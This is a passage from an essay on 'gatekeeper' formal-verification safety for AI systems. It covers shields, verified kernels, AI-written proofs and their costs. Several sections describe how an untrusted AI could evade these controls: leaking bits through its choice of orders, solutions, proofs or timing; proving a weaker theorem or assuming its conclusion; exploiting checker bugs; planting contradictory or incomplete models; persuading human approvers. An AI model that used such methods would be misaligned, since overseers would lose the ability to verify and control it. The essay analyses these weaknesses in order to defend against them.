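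In the small water tank, anyone who can watch the pump can read the policy's orders. If customers draw exactly 1 unit per step, each order moves the sum of the level and the pending inflow up or down by 1. The shield keeps this sum between 2 and 8, and the policy can choose either direction except at those limits. The number of possible sequences of orders grows by a factor of about 1.85 per step, so the policy can send about 0.89 bits per step, or 53 bits in 60 steps, without the shield blocking any order.

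Nora Ammann's demand for a proof of uniqueness would limit the AI to conveying one bit per proposal, since it could only offer the one solution or decline. If there are N admissible solutions, the AI can offer any of them or decline, so it can convey up to log₂(N + 1) bits. With 1,023 solutions, that is ten bits per proposal, so 100 proposals could carry 125 characters of text in a standard eight-bit encoding, compared with 12 characters at one bit per proposal.

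This bound holds only if nothing else about the answer can vary. The same solution may have many valid proofs, so the gatekeeper must discard the proof after checking it and release only the solution. It should also release answers at fixed times, because a delay can carry information too. Even a single bit may be dangerous if someone outside is waiting for an agreed signal.

A specification can allow exactly one answer when the question has only one, such as the total of a set of accounts, or when a single answer is best and this is easy to prove. Suppose two power stations must supply 90 megawatts between them, and producing x megawatts costs x² at the first and 2x² at the second. The cheapest split is 60 and 30, where one more megawatt would cost about the same at either station. Because each station's costs rise more steeply as its output grows, every other split is more expensive, and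 a checker can confirm this with a short calculation. The specification must also fix how to round the answer, or the last digits could carry a message.

Computer programs are much harder to narrow down, since countless programs can do the same job. Requiring the shortest one would narrow the choice drastically, but no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. For such tasks, engineers can only limit the number of admissible solutions and the number of proposals the AI may make.

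Refusals also give the agent information. Gu and Zhu warn that an attacker could use hidden instructions to learn protected facts from refusals, so their harness doesn't disclose which calls it would permit. MENTOR's refusals instead include the rule the agent broke and what to do next. This guidance helps agents finish their tasks, but designers may have to leave some of it out where secrecy matters.

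### The software and hardware under the shield

A synthesised table can be correct while the program that reads it is wrong. Suppose a bug makes the tank's shield read the entry for the next lower level. At level 8 with nothing pending, it uses the entry for level 7 and permits an order of 2. If customers then draw nothing for two steps, the tank overflows. Testing all 18 states would reveal this bug, but timing errors are harder to find. If two agents ask to deploy software at the same moment and the harness checks both requests before recording either, one approval may authorise both. Gu and Zhu therefore require the harness to process requests and events one at a time.

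Engineers can prove the harness's code correct, as *Containment Verification* does with Dafny. But whoever controls the operating system that runs the code can still switch the shield off.

The best-known verified foundation is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C do only what its formal specification allows. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing one another's data unless its configuration permits it.

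This isolation can enforce complete mediation. Engineers can run the policy in one compartment and the shield in another, and give only the shield's compartment access to the pump. If they have set the permissions correctly, the policy can reach the pump only through the shield, whatever the policy does.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested designs of this kind in its HACMS programme from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers used seL4 and other verified components to rebuild the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can also carry a pilot. Professional attackers had taken over the quadcopter before the rebuild. In the main helicopter test, they had six weeks and started with control of the compartment that ran the camera. They could crash that compartment but couldn't reach the flight controls from it. Ammann's 2026 revision of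 Dalrymple's programme thesis treats HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand sustained attack on real machines. It adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, though AI tools may change this.

The attackers' failure is good evidence for isolation because they started inside the system, but it applies only to the kinds of attack they tried. The proof assumes that the processor works as documented. In 2018, researchers disclosed that many common processors could leak data between programs that the operating system had isolated, a flaw that no proof about a kernel's C code could have revealed. The original proof also assumed that the startup code and some assembly routines were correct. It does not cover attacks by someone who opens the case and changes the hardware.

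The proof also doesn't cover the people who run the system. If an operator gives a program access it shouldn't have, the kernel will enforce the wrong permission. Agent harnesses have the same weakness wherever they rely on human approval. Shi and colleagues warn that users can undermine Progent by approving an unsafe expansion, and Gu and Zhu's guarantee does not cover a person who approves malicious software. An AI that can persuade the person who approves its requests can get unsafe actions permitted without bypassing the shield.

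## Whether AI can produce the models and proofs, and be trusted to

A gatekeeper around powerful AI would need far more formal work than people can do by hand. The proof of the small seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, and a model of a power grid would be much larger. Gatekeeper advocates expect AI to do most of this work.

Andrew Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI help would come in time, especially for modelling and measurement. In the discussion of his critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an advocate of formal verification replied that AI theorem provers were improving rapidly and that languages such as Lean can express the foundations of physics, engineering and economics as well as mathematics.

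The two sides were partly talking about different tasks. One is proving a theorem that somebody has already stated, another is writing the specification, and a third is building a model that matches a real system. AI's progress since 2024 has been very uneven across the three.

### Proving a stated theorem

Max Tegmark's 27 per cent success rate for Lean in 2025 came from a benchmark in which AI must write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. Much of the gain came from the set-up. Yao called the model up to 50 times per task, let it search Lean's mathematical library and gave it the checker's error messages. If the checker is reliable, only one attempt has to pass. Without such help or extended reasoning, newer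 American models did about as well as older ones.

AI can now also write very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working mostly on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a community effort to formalise the theorem, which they expected to take years.

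Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal task for an untrusted prover because the theorem's statement fits on one line. Anyone who knows Lean can confirm that the statement is the right one, and the checker then verifies the proof.

### Proofs about software in use

Software that people already use is a harder test, because nobody wrote it with a proof in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. This is called fuzzing. The researchers turned the existing fuzz tests into theorems:

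1. Each fuzz test already contains a small program that passes an input to the library. The researchers compiled this program and the library into machine code.
2. Software converted the test into a formal statement that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of that statement for the proof assistant Rocq, which checked it.

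Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test programs.

If a program can crash, the statement about it is false and the proof fails, so the work also exposed bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

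*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so the same amount would take them 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since machine-written proofs tend to be long-winded and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. Even so, no group of human experts could have written these proofs.

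OpenNET notes that the guarantee excludes errors from running several threads at once, from libraries loaded while the program runs, and from faulty hardware. The proofs also cover only code compiled for RISC-V processors. Most laptops and servers use other processors, for which the same library compiles to different machine code.

Other teams have worked on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program running under Linux on an x86 processor. AI models wrote the proof with expert guidance. Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

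*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved much stronger properties of the messaging app Signal, again at the level of machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's existing code. Tegmark's team had set out to build a verified version of Signal in 2025, so the result is a fair measure of how quickly the field has moved.

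On proofs, then, the advocates were right and the help came soon.

### Writing the specification

The 123 libraries needed little new specification work because "does not crash" means the same for every program. But a decompression library could return an empty file for every input without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody has to write those rules down before a proof can exclude such faults.

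Sometimes a computer can derive specifications from something that people already trust. Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a Rocq program and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The company argues that this will scale because many new features are variations on existing ones, so their specifications follow from the old ones. This method also copies the original's mistakes, and it can't help with a requirement that no existing program or document expresses.

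For Signal, an AI agent wrote the specification under human guidance, and the proofs counted only if they matched the version people had approved. The reviewers knew what to look for because cryptographers have spent decades arguing over definitions such as forward secrecy, but nobody has put similar work into defining "the controller manipulates no one".

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling now that proofs are easy to produce. In one case they discuss, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code product asked a model to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the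 technology, but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things.

### Building a faithful model

AI can also write the model, at least for software. Before reviewing a new virtual machine called Miden, the security firm Trail of Bits had AI agents spend six months building tools for the job. Dahlgren (2026) says in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that these tools included a Lean model of how the machine executes programs, which led to 95 checked proofs about its core library. The tools also exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money.

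A model of software is fairly easy to compare with the original. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because it concerns the formal description and not the standard interpreter.

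The larger water tank gets a new order every minute, so 1.7 million steps would take more than three years. Many of the most informative experiments would also risk flooding the site or cutting off customers' water. Experimenting on a power grid or an epidemic would be far worse, since nobody can reset it and try again.

No results published in 2026 seem to show AI writing a formal model of a physical or social system that proved accurate enough for a safety guarantee. Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis, published in May 2026, still lists such models as a goal. For climate, epidemics and the economy, it suggests that researchers may have to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness. A consistency check would show that the model doesn't contradict itself, but not that it describes the world accurately.

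Dickson's doubts about modelling have therefore held up better than his doubts about timing. But the evidence against AI's ability to model is weak, because few people have tried using it for this. Most of the effort goes into software, partly because its owners can see an immediate benefit.

### Errors that a checker accepts

A proof checker protects people from a dishonest prover only if the prover can't influence what it has to prove. An agent that finds a theorem too hard might prove an easier one under the same name, change a definition, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Axiom, a company whose AI agents verified cryptographic circuits, therefore adds an integrity check that compares the finished theorem with the one the company asked for.

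The checker itself can have bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past errors that could have let someone prove a false statement, and a capable AI under pressure to produce proofs might find a new one. Running every proof through a second, independently written checker makes it much less likely that a proof exploiting such an error will be accepted.

No such remedy exists if the AI also writes the model. Suppose it describes the small water tank with two reasonable-looking assumptions: the tank never holds more than 10 units, since any excess spills, and the next level always equals the current level plus the inflow minus the demand. From level 9 with 2 units pending and no demand, the second assumption gives a level of 11, which contradicts the first. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof that every policy is safe.

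Engineers can catch contradictory assumptions by requiring the AI to supply a concrete system that satisfies all of them, because no such system exists. A consistent model with a small omission is harder to catch. Suppose the AI leaves out one of the 72 transitions in the tank's full model. In that transition, the tank is at level 8 with nothing pending, the policy orders 2 units, nobody draws water, and the tank stays at level 8 with 2 units pending. The shield computed from the incomplete model permits an order of 2 units at level 8, which can make the tank overflow.

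An auditor who checks ten transitions at random has only a 14 per cent chance of finding the gap. Comparing the model with operating records wouldn't reveal it either, because careful operators never order more water when the tank is nearly full, so the records contain no example of the missing transition. Auditing a safety model against data generally has this problem, because a safe system produces the least data near the dangers it avoids.

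A single line can replace all 72 transitions: the next level is ℓ + p − d, where d is 0 or 1. In that form, an AI could remove the transition only by writing an explicit exception for level 8, which a reader would question. Auditors should therefore insist on a short, general model, even if a longer one would let the policy do more.

Two AI systems could also write the model separately, and a solver could find every case in which the two models differ. People would then examine only those cases. This catches independent mistakes, but it misses errors that both systems learned from the same sources or agreed to make.

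### What people must check

The Signal project's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, and so need to audit. These contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read them in 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. Reading the proofs at the same speed would take more than 30 years. The description of the processor can be reused, so a second project on the same kind of chip would have less to audit.

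For a gatekeeper around a physical system, people would have to check:

- the specification, including the definition of every term in it
- the model and its assumptions, especially in states that the system has never been in
- the proof checker and the list of axioms it accepts
- the match between the verified system and the one in operation.

A valid proof may be about a different version of the program, or about a pump that somebody has since replaced. The revised thesis points out that a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe the proof is about the right system, possibly without seeing the company's secrets.

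Reading every line doesn't guarantee that the reader notices what is missing. Ammann's programme is paying for tools that would let a small team direct and audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Its premise is that these agents can help "without needing to be blindly trusted". According to the revised thesis, however, how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and it is an open question whether leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. People can let an AI that is only unreliable draft the models and then look for its mistakes, but if it may be hostile, they have to check every line for possible sabotage, and writing the model themselves could be quicker.

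### ARIA's change of course

ARIA planned to spend £18 million, nearly a third of its Safeguarded AI budget, on adapting AI models to write world models and proofs. It dropped that part of the programme in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway, and that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

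He turned out to be right about proofs within a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used general models to produce much larger proofs than the programme could have. The evidence so far doesn't show whether he was right about world models, and the decision removed one of the few large sources of funding for finding out.

The £18 million went to the programme's software tools, which now have to serve AI agents as their main users. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now often communicate over the internet, where AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. The revised thesis also starts with cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow as the tools improve.

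This order is sensible because AI-written proofs work best for software. But a verified firewall protects a water company from other people's AI. It doesn't limit what the company's own AI may do, which is the purpose of a gatekeeper. Verified software can make a gatekeeper harder to bypass, but someone still has to choose to install one.

The original programme was meant to persuade governments and companies to make that choice. The revised thesis puts more emphasis on making society resilient, because international agreement is now less likely. Over the two years in which proofs became much easier to produce, the people running the largest gatekeeper programme became less hopeful that anyone would require gatekeepers.

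### What a developer gives up

Developers have good reasons to use verification tools. Bugs cost them money, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to want difficult proof tasks for training, because a model can't easily cheat a proof checker that requires correctness in every case. But *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it is available. AI can make specifications and proofs easier to produce, but institutional inertia may remain.

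Accepting a gatekeeper burdens a developer more than using a tool does. The developer has to pay for the model, the specification and the audit. Its AI has to wait for a check before it acts, and can't take safe actions that nobody has proved safe. The developer also can't deploy the AI in a new market until somebody has modelled that market.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a proof-checking gatekeeper would reduce an AI's overall ability to complete tasks. The closest figures come from safety layers for language-model agents. CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' completion rate by 13.4 percentage points, while MENTOR helped agents succeed at tasks that included following the rules. A gatekeeper that demands a proof for every action would probably lower completion rates more than CaMeL did.

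Even a modest cost can be too much for a developer that doesn't bear the full cost of an accident. Suppose an AI system earns £100 million a year. A gatekeeper would reduce that by £13 million, and the modelling and auditing would cost another £5 million. The gatekeeper would also remove a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that does £10 billion of damage. That protection is worth £100 million a year to society, more than the £18 million it costs. But if the developer has only £1 billion to lose, the protection is worth just £10 million a year to it, so it has no financial reason to use the gatekeeper.

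If AI made the modelling and auditing free, the cost would fall to £13 million, and the developer would still decline. The remaining cost comes from work that the gatekeeper blocks, and the amount it blocks depends on how much of the world the model covers and how precisely.

The developer would decide differently if a law made it insure against the full damage, or if a customer refused to buy without a certificate. If certification brought in a contract worth £20 million a year, the developer in this example would accept the gatekeeper without any law. Power grid operators and medical device makers might insist on a certificate, because regulators already expect evidence of safety from them, but people who use general assistants buy them without one.
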